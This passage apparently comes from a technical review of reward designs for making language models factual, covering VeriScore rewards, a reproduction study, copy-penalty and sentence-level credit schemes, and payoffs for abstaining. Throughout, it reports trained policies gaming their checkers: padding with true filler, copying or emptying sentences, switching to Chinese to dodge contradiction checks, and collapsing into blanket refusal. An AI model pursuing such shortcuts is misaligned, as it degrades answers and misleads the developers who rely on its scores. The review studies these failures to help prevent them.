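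| All three (λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The second and third rows show why precision and detail are not enough. Adding the detail term improved both, but GPT-4o judged the answers worse. The researchers found that the model had inflated its scores with correct but less relevant general statements.

The main model uses only the factuality and relevance terms, with λ set to zero. Its precision rose by 23.1 points and its number of supported claims by 23%, without a loss in overall quality. Training with DPO gave almost the same precision, 67.8%, but a win rate of only 37.8%. So the main advantage of reinforcement learning here was that it kept the answers useful.

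The relevance term is small, though, so it can offset only a limited amount of padding. In the example of eight supported claims out of ten, losing the comparison lowers the reward by 0.1. Adding six true filler claims raises the first term by slightly less than that, and adding seven raises it by slightly more. A policy that can easily produce true filler may still earn a higher reward by padding.

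The researchers used VeriScore to compute both the reward and the final scores, but ran it with different models in each case. They did no human evaluation.

### An attempt to reproduce the gains

In October 2026, Amatya and colleagues published a reproduction of five factuality methods. FLAME, FactAlign and the reward of Xilun Chen and colleagues were built for long answers. The other two, KnowRL and FAITH, use rewards designed for short questions with known answers, although the FAITH paper presents FAITH as a general method.

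The team first rebuilt each method in its original setting but could not fully reproduce any of them. FLAME's advantage over ordinary tuning on biographies was 2.6 points, compared with 5.6 in the original paper. The claim that FLAME does not reduce helpfulness did not hold up either. Its answers won 37.7% of comparisons with the ordinary model, compared with 51.2% in the original paper. FactAlign's released model scored 2.7 points higher on F1@100 than the model it was trained from. When the team retrained FactAlign on a smaller model, without part of the original data mixture, the score fell by 2.6 points.

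In a later test, training with the reward of Xilun Chen and colleagues raised precision by 1.1 points on biographies and 2.8 points on a set of factual instructions from users, compared with 21.2 and 19.5 points in the original study. The number of supported claims fell slightly, whereas it rose in the original.

The team then trained all five methods on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and scored them in the same way. These are the results on 490 biographies:

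| Method | Claims per answer | Supported | Supported and relevant | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 27.6 | 12.0 | 10.6 | 0.351 |
| FLAME | 23.5 | 10.6 | 9.7 | 0.338 |
| FactAlign | 27.1 | 11.7 | 10.4 | 0.343 |
| KnowRL | 29.8 | 11.3 | 10.0 | 0.281 |
| Reward of Xilun Chen and colleagues | 25.4 | 10.1 | 9.0 | 0.342 |
| FAITH | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.374 |

FAITH ranks first on precision alone, but its answers average less than half a supported claim. It was the only model that stopped writing biographies. Its supervised stage trains on short reference answers, and after that stage the average biography had shrunk from 274 words to 3. FAITH's F1@20 was about 0.04, against 0.37 for the untrained model.

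None of the models that still wrote full answers had significantly better precision than the untrained model. The reward of Xilun Chen and colleagues gave the best F1@20, 0.383, but this was not significantly better than the untrained model's 0.370. After the team removed irrelevant claims, the advantage grew to 0.017 and was statistically significant, but it disappeared with a slightly larger K. The results on the user instructions were similar.

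Every method except FAITH produced filler in 178 to 223 of the 490 biographies. In one run with the reward of Xilun Chen and colleagues, the model was asked about the garden designer Diego Suarez. It said it might not have any information about him, then explained that garden designers plan gardens and consider the soil and climate. The factuality term gave this answer 0.93. A plain admission of ignorance would have scored 0 because it contains no claims to check. When asked about Rangi Te Kanawa, the model switched to the soprano Kiri Te Kanawa and scored 0.67.

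Amatya and colleagues describe this as reward hacking and show that the reward rises with the number of filler claims. But their figures don't show that training created the filler. The untrained model averaged 1.4 filler claims per biography, and the model trained with this reward averaged 1.1. On the user instructions, the averages were 4.0 and 4.4. These counts are upper limits, because human checks suggest that the relevance filter removes too much. The reward favours a habit the model already had. The falling win rates in the original paper are better evidence that longer training makes this habit worse.

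The team also scored every model's answers with the rewards of all five methods. The model trained with FLAME scored lower on FLAME's own reward than the untrained model did, so FLAME's training is unlikely to have improved the model.

### How far the reproduction counts against the method

The reproduction had a much smaller budget than the original work. Amatya and colleagues trained each method once, so they couldn't measure variation between runs. In the alignment stage, they trained small adapters (sets of added weights) instead of updating the whole model. For the reward of Xilun Chen and colleagues, they ran 400 steps, about a tenth of the original number, and the average reward barely rose, from 0.704 in the first 80 steps to 0.718 in the last 80. This run therefore can't show what happens when a policy learns to raise that reward substantially. The reproduction team predicted a gain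 far below the published one.

The short reinforcement learning run doesn't explain the whole gap, because part of the published gain was missing before that run began. In the original paper, the supervised stage alone raised precision on biographies from 25.9% to 36.5%. In the reproduction, the supervised stage used the same released training answers but barely changed precision (35.3% against 35.1%). The reason for this difference isn't clear.

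*Only Say What You Know*, from another group, trained several models with the same reward as a baseline for its own method. On Llama-3.1-8B, average precision over five benchmarks barely changed, from 62.9% to 63.0%. Recall rose from 67.7% to 80.6%, which improved F1. The higher recall is a benefit if the added claims are relevant, which VeriScore doesn't check. Researchers have less reason to tune a rival's method than their own, so this is weaker evidence than a dedicated reproduction. Still, two outside groups have now failed to find the large gain in precision.

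### Rewarding recall of what the model knows

In *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) replace the arbitrary K with a list of facts for each question. They sample eight answers from the base model, split them into claims and check each claim against Wikipedia. The supported claims, minus duplicates and trivia, become a checklist of facts the model can state. The researchers also use the supported and refuted claims to train a small model that estimates, without searching, whether a claim is true.

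During reinforcement learning, a verifier compares each new answer with the checklist. If the list has ten facts, and the answer gets six right, contradicts one and leaves out three, its recall is 6 ÷ 10. Its precision on the checklist is 6 ÷ 7, because precision ignores omissions. The small truth-estimating model scores every claim in the answer, including those outside the list. Filler doesn't raise recall, because the checklist comes from answers to the question, but it can still raise the average truth score.

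The researchers varied the weights of these terms in training runs that started from the pretrained Qwen2.5-14B model. The precision and recall below are for LongWiki, a benchmark of questions based on Wikipedia, with K set to 32. The win rate is for LongFact, another set of long-answer questions.

| Reward | Precision | Recall | Win rate over base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.435 | 0.661 | – |
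| Checklist terms only | 0.424 | 0.678 | 95.0% |
| Truth score only | 0.724 | 0.369 | 36.8% |
| Both, half the weight on truth | 0.552 | 0.681 | 94.6% |

Training on the truth score alone made the model say little, while training on the checklist alone made it cover more ground with slightly more errors. Training on both improved precision without lowering recall. The win rates are less impressive than they look, because the opponent was a pretrained model with ten examples in its prompt and no training as an assistant. But the method also raised precision and recall on LongFact when the researchers applied it to the instruction-tuned version of the model.

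In a separate comparison on a version of Qwen2.5-14B already trained to reason, the researchers tested a cruder reward, FActScore plus the number of claims. Training with it worked almost as well as their own method, with an F1@64 on LongFact of 0.685 compared with 0.692. FActScore alone gave 0.504. Much of the improvement therefore seems to come from including any incentive to keep answers detailed.

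The checklist also speeds up training. Preparing it takes about 20 hours, but scoring an answer then takes around 2 seconds, compared with nearly 11 for FActScore, and needs no searches. However, the policy can learn only to express what the base model already knew, because the checklist leaves out facts that never appeared in the base model's eight sampled answers.

### Scoring the whole answer as pass or fail

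Tong Chen and colleagues instead gave each whole answer a single score of 0 or 1, without splitting it into claims. A model gains nothing by adding true filler, because an answer that already passes can't score any higher.

Answers with fewer claims are more likely to pass the fact check. If each claim has an independent 5% chance of contradicting the evidence, an answer with 30 claims passes 21% of the time and one with 14 claims passes 49% of the time. The KL penalty has to counter this incentive to be brief. In one test with a coefficient of 0.001, the model learned to give brief, uninformative answers, and raising the coefficient to 0.003 prevented this. The main run on Qwen3-8B used 0.001 without this problem, so the safe value probably differs between models.

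In that run, the average biography went from 30.0 claims to 13.6, while the number of correct claims hardly changed, from 8.8 to 8.6, so nearly all the claims the model cut were unsupported. Over two long-answer benchmarks, the share of incorrect claims fell from 61.9% to 37.5%. A VeriScore reward lowered it to 40.6%, but the model's score on AlpacaEval, a test of general answer quality, dropped from 54.7 to 42.2. With the pass-or-fail reward, the score was 53.9.

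The researchers also tried intermediate designs. Converting VeriScore to pass or fail at a threshold of 0.5 still made answers worse. Rewarding the share of claims that nothing contradicted led the model to add correct but less relevant statements. When the verifier gave a rating from 0 to 10 instead of a verdict, the model learned which styles got higher ratings. Only combining a single verdict with a check of the whole answer avoided these problems.

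This result hasn't replicated well elsewhere either. *Only Say What You Know* trained Qwen3-8B with the same reward, and precision on biographies fell from 30.7% to 29.6%. In the original paper, it had risen from about 24% to 54%. The two papers used different training questions and scoring tools, which may explain some of the difference, but hardly all of it.

### Filtering claims before the answer

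Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, propose a way to stop GRPO from reinforcing false sentences in good answers, for questions that come with evidence and a known answer. A verifier checks each sentence of the model's reasoning. If a sentence in an output with a positive advantage contradicts the evidence, the algorithm reverses the sign of the advantage for the words in that sentence, making them less likely. It also reverses the sign for supported sentences in bad outputs. In open-ended answers, this second rule could reinforce filler, since its only requirement is that the evidence supports the sentence.

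*Only Say What You Know* describes calibration-aware generation, a method that uses the fact-checker to build training examples rather than to compute a reward. The model first writes its reasoning and an answer. VeriScore checks each step of the reasoning, and a step counts as reliable if a large enough share of its claims is supported. GPT-5 then rewrites the answer to keep only what rests on reliable steps, without adding anything new. In a sample of 1,000 answers, the rewriting raised the average factuality score from 67.8% to 79.8%.

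The model trains on the labelled reasoning and the rewritten answers. It learns to mark each of its own steps as reliable or unreliable without search, and to leave the unreliable ones out of its answer. Smaller models get a second stage, in which a larger model trained the same way corrects their output word by word.

| Model | Precision before | Precision after | Recall before | Recall after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
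| Qwen3-8B | 60.2% | 70.8% | 79.4% | 73.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | 62.7% | 72.5% | 79.9% | 78.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.9% | 70.4% | 67.7% | 79.0% |

These figures are averages over five benchmarks, measured before the second stage. That stage raised Qwen3-8B's recall back to 76.8% and lowered its precision by about one point. With the complete method, the Qwen3 models' final answers were 56–63% shorter. The labels influence what the model writes. Answers grew longer when the researchers relabeled unreliable steps as reliable, and shorter when they did the reverse.

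The threshold for calling a step reliable involves the same trade-off as the rewards. Requiring support for 40–50% of a step's claims gave the best results. A lower threshold let more errors into the answer, and a higher one removed useful facts. VeriScore both labelled the training data and graded the results, and it gives full credit for filler, so the gains still need to be tested with a different scorer and a relevance check.

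## Rewards for claims supported by supplied sources

A search assistant usually answers from documents it has just retrieved, a set-up called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Fact-checking is simpler here than in the last section because the evidence is already in the prompt. A checker compares each sentence of the answer with the retrieved passages, and the reward is the share of sentences the passages support. *EvidenceRL* (2026) describes using GRPO on medical diagnosis and bar exam questions to train for consistency with evidence.

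This reward measures whether the supplied sources support an answer, so an answer that repeats a false passage can get full marks. Even when every passage is true, the reward can encourage copying, because the easiest way to write a supported sentence is to copy one from the sources.

### Why copying raises the reward

Divide an answer's sentences into those copied from the passages and those the model wrote itself. Let ρ be the copied share, s_c the share of copied sentences that the checker accepts, and s_a the share of self-written sentences that it accepts. Then:

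reward = ρ × s_c + (1 − ρ) × s_a = s_a + ρ(s_c − s_a)

If s_c is larger than s_a, the reward rises with every sentence that the model copies instead of writing. Suppose the checker accepts 80% of self-written sentences (s_a = 0.80) and 95% of copied ones (s_c = 0.95). With 40% of sentences copied, the reward is 0.80 + 0.40 × 0.15 = 0.86. With 73% copied, it is 0.91, even though the sentences the model writes itself are no more reliable.

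Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) gave this derivation in *Copying Is Not Grounding* and also measured the gap. They counted a sentence as copied if at least half its words lay in runs of five or more words that also occur in the passages. They then sampled answers from four open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. On every model and set of questions, the checker rejected self-written sentences 1.8 to 8.1 times as often as copied ones. Self-written sentences did contain errors more often in an existing collection of answers with human labels, at 12.2% compared with 1.9% for copied ones.

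The checker also accepted self-written sentences more often when their wording was closer to a passage, with acceptance rates of 91.4% for the closest third and 74.8% for the furthest third. A policy can therefore increase its reward by paraphrasing closely, even if a rule stops it from copying.

### What models learned from the reward

Pham and colleagues then trained Qwen3.5-9B on this reward using GRPO, with 3,689 questions with passages and eight answers per question. The results below are for ASQA, a set of factual questions that call for long answers. Exact match is the share of the known short answers that appear in the model's text. A sentence is "empty" if the question alone supports it, such as "The song was released" in reply to a question about a song. The table gives empty sentences as a share of the supported sentences the model wrote itself.

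| Training | Reward | Copied words | Length in words | Empty sentences | Refusals | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 87.1 | 38.8% | 74 | 21.5% | 6.1% | 45.5 |
| GRPO | 98.9 | 72.8% | 14 | 18.1% | 0.0% | 27.6 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 92.3 | 39.2% | 60 | 28.5% | 14.7% | 41.8 |
| Copy penalty | 92.0 | 11.8% | 37 | 67.4% | 64.5% | 20.2 |
| DPO | 94.6 | 53.4% | 56 | 16.9% | 1.7% | 41.8 |

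Plain GRPO, with no KL penalty, brought the reward close to its maximum while the answers got much worse. By the end of training, 81% of them contained no sentence the model had written itself. Copying can't explain the whole rise in reward. The checker accepted about 96% of the base model's copied sentences, so an answer made entirely of such sentences would score about 96, below the 98.9 that the policy reached. The policy had also shortened its answers to about one sentence, which probably let it choose the sentence most likely to be accepted.

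Llama-3.1-8B reached the same result by learning to write empty sentences instead of copying, most often "A film was made" and "A song was released". The share of its words that were copied fell from 45.5% to 4.6%. Its reward reached 99.8, while its exact match score fell from 35.2 to 0.5.

An older experiment had a better outcome. In *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023) trained models to summarise BBC news articles in one sentence. The reward came from a classifier that estimated whether the article supported the summary. They warned that this could lead to copying or vaguer summaries, so they added a KL penalty. After training, the classifier accepted 94.7% of summaries from their largest model, which had 11 billion parameters, up from 63.9%. Copied passages remained very short. Human raters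 found 56.6% of summaries fully supported, up from 27.3%, and also rated the summaries as more relevant and concise.

Some of the gain came from leaving out details. The researchers examined 60 edits that changed the classifier's verdict during training, most of them from unsupported to supported. In 27, the policy had dropped a detail, and in 13 it had replaced one with something broader, for example saying that astronauts "returned to Earth" instead of "landed in Florida". The smallest model, with 220 million parameters, halved the length of its summaries. The large model didn't resort to copying, perhaps because it had copied little before training, whereas Qwen3.5-9B already took more than a third of its words from the passages.

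### How a penalty moves the problem

A KL penalty is the usual protection against this kind of drift. Pham and colleagues used a coefficient of 0.04, and copying stayed at the base model's level. But refusals more than doubled, answers became shorter, and more of the self-written sentences were empty. On two harder question sets held out of training, the two Qwen models refused 44–76% of the time.

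By Lambert's formula for the ideal policy, with a coefficient of 0.04, an answer that scores 0.91 gains a factor of about 3.5 in probability relative to one that scores 0.86, however it earned the extra 0.05. The researchers argue, plausibly, that a larger coefficient would only shrink the reward gain and the shortcuts together, but they tested only 0 and 0.04.

Their other defence subtracted a penalty for copying:

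reward − λ × share of words copied

They set λ to the gap between s_c and s_a, so that copying a sentence would not get a higher reward than writing one. In the worked example, λ would be 0.15, and a copied sentence would be worth 0.95 − 0.15 = 0.80, the same as a self-written one. But if the checker accepts empty sentences 99% of the time, they are still worth 0.99, which makes them the best option.

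In line with this pattern, training reduced copying to 11.8% of words and raised empty sentences to 67.4% and refusals to 64.5%. The average reward was 92.0, so the checker must have accepted most of the refusals as supported. Across all four models, 47.2% of the refusals after this training were on questions that the passages at least partly answered.

Controlling for copying in the training data didn't fully prevent it either. The researchers built DPO pairs in which both answers had nearly the same length and share of copied words, but the share of copied words in the policy's answers still rose from 38.8% to 44.9%. Learning to prefer the better-supported answer was enough to make the policy copy more of the passages' wording.

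A penalty makes one shortcut less rewarding but leaves the others unchanged, so the policy moves to the next shortcut unless honest work is now the easiest way to score. Ji, Kwak and colleagues (2026) saw this happen several times in a row in *What Makes a Medical Checker Trainable?*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer medical questions with a search tool, using GPT-4o-mini to check its claims against the search results.

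| What the researchers had added | What the policy did |
|---|---|
| The checker alone | Cut its answers from 394 to 130 characters |
| A penalty for very short or badly formatted answers | Stopped searching in 98% of samples |
| A bonus for searching | Searched, but cut its answers again, to 141 characters |
| Limits on searches and turns, set by question difficulty | Wrote 64.4% of its answers in Chinese |

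The researchers think Chinese answers were less likely to count as contradictions because the checker's instructions were written for English. Telling the model to answer in English ended this.

Ji and colleagues attribute the sequence of shortcuts to the strength of the checker's signal, because training with a small medical classifier that accepted only 54% of claims didn't produce it. Their evidence for the sequence is convincing, but their evidence for this explanation is too mixed to be convincing. The same classifier accepted 85.3% of another model's claims, and the sequence didn't appear there either. Each configuration also had only one training run. A third checker labelled over 97% of claims neutral and so gave almost no training signal, yet the resulting answers matched doctors' reference answers about as well as those trained with the classifier.

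A model that does its own searching can also exploit the reward through its choice of evidence. *MedAgent-R1* (2026) describes two ways to do this. The model can retrieve too little, so that there is less to be faithful to, or so much that almost any claim has support. Its design penalises each search and rewards a correct answer only if the answer also passes the support test. *GLoC-EHR* (2026), a system that reasons over patient records, has a term for whether the listed evidence is enough to predict the outcome. As a reward, this term favoured shorter lists of evidence, so the designers made it a loss, which training reduces directly through the model's probabilities instead of by ranking sampled answers.

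### Giving credit sentence by sentence

Pham and colleagues propose a repair called Authored-Sentence Credit (ASC). It changes which sentences earn anything and what each one competes with. Every sentence in a sampled answer goes through three tests:

1. **Copying.** If at least half the words lie in runs of five or more that also occur in the passages, the credit is 0.
2. **Emptiness.** The checker reads the sentence with the question in place of the passages. If the question alone supports it, the credit is 0.
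3. **Support.** The checker estimates the probability *p* that the passages support the sentence. If *p* is 0.5 or less, the credit is 0. Otherwise the credit is 1 − ln *p* ÷ ln 0.5, which gives 0.26 at a probability of 0.6, 0.85 at 0.9 and 1 at certainty.

GRPO gives a whole answer one advantage, so it would blur the distinction these tests make. When the researchers applied ordinary GRPO to the base models' answers, it reinforced 72.0% of the copied sentences that it affected, and 75.5% of the supported, non-empty sentences that the models wrote themselves.

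ASC instead compares each sentence with all the sentences in all the answers to the same question:

advantage = (sentence's credit − mean credit of all sentences) ÷ their standard deviation

Take a group of two answers with three sentences each. The checker accepts all of answer A, but one of its sentences is copied. Answer B has two good self-written sentences and one that the passages don't support. Ordinary GRPO gives A a reward of 1 and B a reward of 0.67. If the checker is certain about every sentence it accepts, the advantages are:

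| Sentence | Ordinary GRPO | ASC |
|---|---|---|
| A: two good self-written sentences | +1.00 | +0.71 |
| A: one copied sentence | +1.00 | −1.41 |
| B: two good self-written sentences | −1.00 | +0.71 |
| B: one unsupported sentence | −1.00 | −1.41 |

Ordinary GRPO reinforces the copied sentence and suppresses two good ones. With ASC, a sentence that fails any test always gets the lowest advantage in its group, and that advantage is negative whenever another sentence has received credit. Li and Ng's method also adjusts the training signal for individual sentences, but it does not test for copying or emptiness.

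Both parts of the change matter. In a comparison run, the researchers kept the sentence-by-sentence advantage but rewarded any supported sentence. On every set of questions, all four models then copied more than they had before training. In another run, on Qwen3.5-9B, the researchers kept the tests but went back to one advantage per answer. The model wrote more supported sentences of its own, but a larger share of its sentences was unsupported on four of the five question sets.

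### Results under other evaluators

The researchers trained four models with ASC and tested each on five sets of questions, three of which had played no part in training. Two evaluators that had not supplied the reward did the main scoring. Gemma-4-31B, a general language model, judged which self-written sentences were unsupported, and a small checker called MiniCheck-Flan-T5 counted the supported ones. These are averages over the five sets:

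| Model | Unsupported share of self-written sentences | Supported self-written sentences per answer | Copied words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 4.7% → 2.9% | 2.2 → 3.0 | 28% → 22% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 7.0% → 5.4% | 2.2 → 3.0 | 30% → 24% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.9% → 10.9% | 1.1 → 1.6 | 38% → 25% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 24.9% → 16.1% | 0.9 → 1.6 | 40% → 25% |

ASC lowered the error rate in all 20 combinations of model and question set, by a median of 38%, and the decrease was statistically significant in 14. The rival methods lowered it by 31–36%, but nearly always made the models copy more, refuse more, or write shorter or emptier answers. On Qwen3.5-4B, GRPO with a KL penalty had an average error rate of 3.1%, lower than ASC's, but the model refused 43.9% of the questions.

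The absolute error rates depend heavily on the evaluator. On one set of questions that call for explanations, Qwen3.5-9B's error rate fell from 6.0% to 3.4% as measured by Gemma, and from 29.1% to 21.2% as measured by MiniCheck-Flan-T5. Gemma counted a sentence as an error only if its probability of answering "Yes, supported" was below 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, a cut-off that the researchers had chosen to match human labels.

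Human annotators found a smaller improvement. For 250 of the same questions, they read one random self-written sentence from each version of Llama-3.1-8B, without knowing which version had produced it. The share of unsupported sentences fell by a quarter, from 33.2% to 24.8%, compared with a 38% reduction calculated from Gemma's figures for that model and question set.

Whole answers improved little, if at all. Two language models used as judges rated the ASC answer above the base model's in 51.0% and 49.1% of comparisons, counting each tie as half. The human annotators preferred the ASC answer in 22 of 75 pairs and the base model's in 12, and called the rest ties. The other methods did worse than ASC, since neither judge model rated any of them above the base model overall.

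### Limits of the repair

The copy test matches only exact words, so a close paraphrase passes. The researchers checked for near-copies and found fewer than in the base model's answers in 17 of the 20 combinations. ASC also doesn't test relevance, so a policy can earn credit for supported statements that don't answer the question. When asked about the tax rate on lottery winnings in California, one trained model explained the tax and then added that jackpots are payable over 30 years. The largest model had 9 billion parameters, and each rival method had one training run per model.

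Some developers would also reject giving copied sentences no credit. In *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations*, Long, Wu and colleagues (2025) train models to copy more. Like Pham and colleagues, they note that copied text contains fewer errors, and they add that readers can check a quotation directly. Using DPO pairs built from only 365 examples, they raised Llama-3-8B's accuracy on the FaithEval benchmark to 92.8%, compared with 80.2% for the best rival method. They also filtered the pairs for relevance and fluency, which the plain support reward doesn't do. More copying is a reasonable aim for a legal or medical tool that should quote its sources. Pham and colleagues accept that some applications need quotations and suggest that plain support rewards already provide them, but their own plain GRPO run produced 14-word answers that had lost much of the information.

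FaithEval also shows the risk of trusting the source. Its passages contradict well-known facts, and an answer counts as correct if it follows the passage. A high score therefore means the model will repeat a falsehood when a document contains it.

Tan, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *CTRL-RAG*, call such answers "faithfully wrong". They reward an answer according to how much less probable it becomes when they remove the most important supporting document. A copied sentence is likely to score well, since the model would rarely produce the same words without the document. To prevent faithfully wrong answers, they multiply the score by 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't, which they can do only for questions with a known answer.

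ASC's clearest failure is on questions that the passages don't answer. The base models refused 575 times in the tests, and Gemma found that the passages lacked the answer in 85.4% of those cases, so most of the refusals were right. After ASC training, the models answered most of those questions anyway. Gemma compared 181 of these answers with the refusals they replaced, and the answers won only 32.3% of the time. A refusal makes no claims for the passages to support, so it normally earns no credit, and training gives the policy no incentive to learn when to refuse.

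## Setting the payoffs for unverifiable answers and for abstaining

A developer can teach a model when to refuse by giving "I don't know" a payoff of its own. Let a right answer pay *c*, a wrong one *w* and an abstention *a*, and let *p* be the model's chance of being right. Answering earns more on average than abstaining when:

pc + (1 − p)w > a

Solving for *p* gives the bar that the model's chance of being right has to clear:

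p > (a − w) ÷ (c − w)

### Why right-or-wrong grading favours guessing

Ordinary grading gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so a guess with any chance of being right scores better on average than abstaining. A guess with a 1% chance of being right averages 0.01 points, while an abstention gets 0. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove that abstaining is never the best response under such grading, whatever the model believes about the right answer. They argue that this is why models keep making things up even after training meant to stop it. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

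Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine grade this way. They propose stating a confidence target *t* in each question and deducting t ÷ (1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If a right answer earns 1 point and abstaining earns 0, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the chance of being right is above *t*. The penalty is 9 points for a target of 90% and 3 points for a target of 75% (the paper prints 2, which doesn't fit its formula). Because the target is part of the question, the same model can be more cautious on some questions than on others. The proposal is for benchmarks, but the same payoffs would work as a training reward.

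*AA-Omniscience* (2025) describes a benchmark that penalises wrong guesses. It also defines a "hallucination rate", which is how often a model guesses when it doesn't know the answer. This rate doesn't count right answers, so a model that refused every question would score a perfect 0%.

### Rewards with three outcomes

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained models with a reward of +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. Under this scheme, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the answer's chance of being right is above 1/2. They compared it with a binary reward that also gives −1 for abstaining.

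The two rewards differ most on hard questions. If every answer in a GRPO group is either wrong or an abstention, the two-way reward gives them all the same score, so every advantage is zero. The three-way reward scores abstentions above the group's average, which reinforces them. In a group that also contains right answers, an abstention still scores above average whenever wrong answers outnumber right ones.

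The researchers trained on one set of factual questions, CRAG, and tested on that set and three others. These are the averages for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Setting | Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No documents | None | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| No documents | Two-way reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% |
| No documents | Three-way reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |
| With retrieved documents | None | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
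| With retrieved documents | Two-way reward | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| With retrieved documents | Three-way reward | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |

The two-way reward eliminated almost all abstentions. The three-way reward produced fewer right answers than the two-way reward, but far fewer wrong ones. On CRAG questions that almost no method could answer, the three-way model abstained 84.5% of the time and was wrong the other 15.5%, while the two-way model was wrong nearly every time.

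Wei and colleagues also changed the payoff for abstaining. The results below are for CRAG with retrieved documents, and the bars follow from the formula.

| Payoff for abstaining | Bar | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Behaviour moved in the direction the formula predicts. The researchers conclude that 0 is the best payoff because it gives the highest "truthfulness" score, the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones. But that score values right answers, wrong answers and abstentions exactly as the reward with a payoff of 0 does, which nearly guarantees the result. If the score gave half a point for abstaining, the model trained with +0.5 would score higher, at 51.6 against 49.2. The right payoff depends on how much harm a wrong answer does in the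 intended use. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports the same trade-off, and finds that moderate payoffs for abstaining reduce accuracy less in larger models.

The pass-or-fail reward of Tong Chen and colleagues is an extreme case, because it gives 1 for an abstention and 1 for a right answer. The bar for answering is then 1, so even a model that is certain earns no more by answering than by abstaining. Qwen3-8B still answered many questions after this training, abstaining on 55.2% of PopQA, a set of factual questions, and 27.5% of GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. It also became more accurate on the questions it attempted. On PopQA it got 40.2% of them right, up from 22.3% before training, and on GPQA 60.9%, up from 49.4%. The KL penalty probably kept it answering, because when right answers and abstentions earn the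 same reward, the optimal policy keeps the starting model's ratio of right answers to abstentions.

### How training collapses into refusal

*KnowRL* (2025), which did poorly on biographies in the reproduction described earlier, uses a reward designed for short questions. As Amatya and colleagues describe it, the correctness term gives +2 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and +1 for a refusal. If the model is right with probability *p*, answering averages 2*p* − (1 − *p*) = 3*p* − 1, which is more than the reward for refusing only if *p* is above 2/3. A model that is right half the time averages 0.5 by answering, which is less than the 1 it gets for refusing.

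Amatya and colleagues trained five models with this reward, and four of them ended up refusing almost everything. The runs differed in learning rate, because the released code sets it ten times higher than the value in the paper, and in whether a supervised "cold-start" stage came first.

| Cold start | Learning rate | Refusals, first fifth of training | Refusals, last fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.00001 | 0.2% | 0.2% |
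| No | 0.00001 | 7.2% | 96.8% |
| No, with a bug in the factuality term fixed | 0.00001 | 7.4% | 98.3% |
| No | 0.0001 | 65.2% | 100.0% |
| Yes | 0.0001 | 0.9% | 98.4% |

The first run used the paper's own settings, so the published claim of stable training holds. But its average reward was only −0.64, and even a badly formatted refusal earns at least 0, so the model would have scored higher by refusing. It hadn't learned to do so because the cold start had made refusals rare (in one test it reduced them from 22.7% to 3.7%), and GRPO can't reinforce an answer that it never samples. Such a run is stable only as long as the model doesn't learn to refuse.

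On 500 questions from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the released *KnowRL* model's refusal rate rose from 10.2% to 93.0%, and its number of right answers fell from nine to two. Its reported accuracy rose from 2.00% to 5.71% because that measure leaves out refusals.

*KARL* (2026) describes how a three-way reward can cause such a collapse, which it calls an "abstention trap". Early in training, the groups that influence abstention mostly contain only wrong answers and abstentions, so nearly every update makes abstaining more likely. Once all the answers in a group are abstentions, their advantages are zero, so training can't reverse the collapse. This can happen before the model has explored the right answers. The runs of Wei and colleagues avoided the trap, so a three-way reward does not always cause it.

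A high bar for answering can also make a model abstain on questions that it can answer reliably. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on grade-school mathematics with 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer. Under this scheme, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only if the chance of being right is above a bar of λ ÷ (1 + λ). The model was right 70.1% of the time before training, so answering and abstaining had the same average reward at λ = 0.701 ÷ 0.299, or 2.34.

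At a quarter of the break-even penalty, the model abstained on 1–3% of new problems. At four times the penalty, the model should, under the formula, have answered whenever its chance of being correct was above 90%. Instead it abstained on at least 99% of problems, including every one it had solved in all eight attempts before training. Training seems to have shifted the decision for all the problems together, roughly according to the average success rate. At 1.25 times the break-even penalty, the model still answered 94% of the problems, because training had raised its accuracy above the new threshold of about 75%.

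Standard GRPO can also move the confidence bar for answering without the developer noticing. In a group of eight responses where seven abstain and one attempts the question, dividing by the standard deviation gives the attempt an advantage of +2.6 if it is right and −2.6 if it is wrong, whatever the penalty. This makes the effective bar 50%, even if the developer chose a penalty of 9 to set it at 90%. Bottman and Oblomkov credit this finding to Che and colleagues (2026) and left the division out of their own training.

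### Claims that a test can refute but not confirm

In the mathematics experiment, "I don't know" was the safe option because it always earned the same reward. A claim about the world can become the safe option in the same way if it can't be checked. One wrong output proves that a program has a bug, but no number of passed tests proves that it has none. A reward for reviewing code can therefore verify the answer "buggy" when it comes with a failing input, but can't verify the answer "correct".

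Bottman and Oblomkov studied what a model learns if the reward function gives credit for unchecked answers. They showed it short Python functions, half of them correct and half with a bug caused by one deliberate change. In one example, the function should return the *n*th term of an arithmetic progression. The correct version computes a + (n − 1) × d, and the buggy version uses n − 2 instead of n − 1. With a = 1, n = 5 and d = 2, the correct version returns 9 and the buggy version returns 7, so this input is a valid counterexample.

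The reward was:

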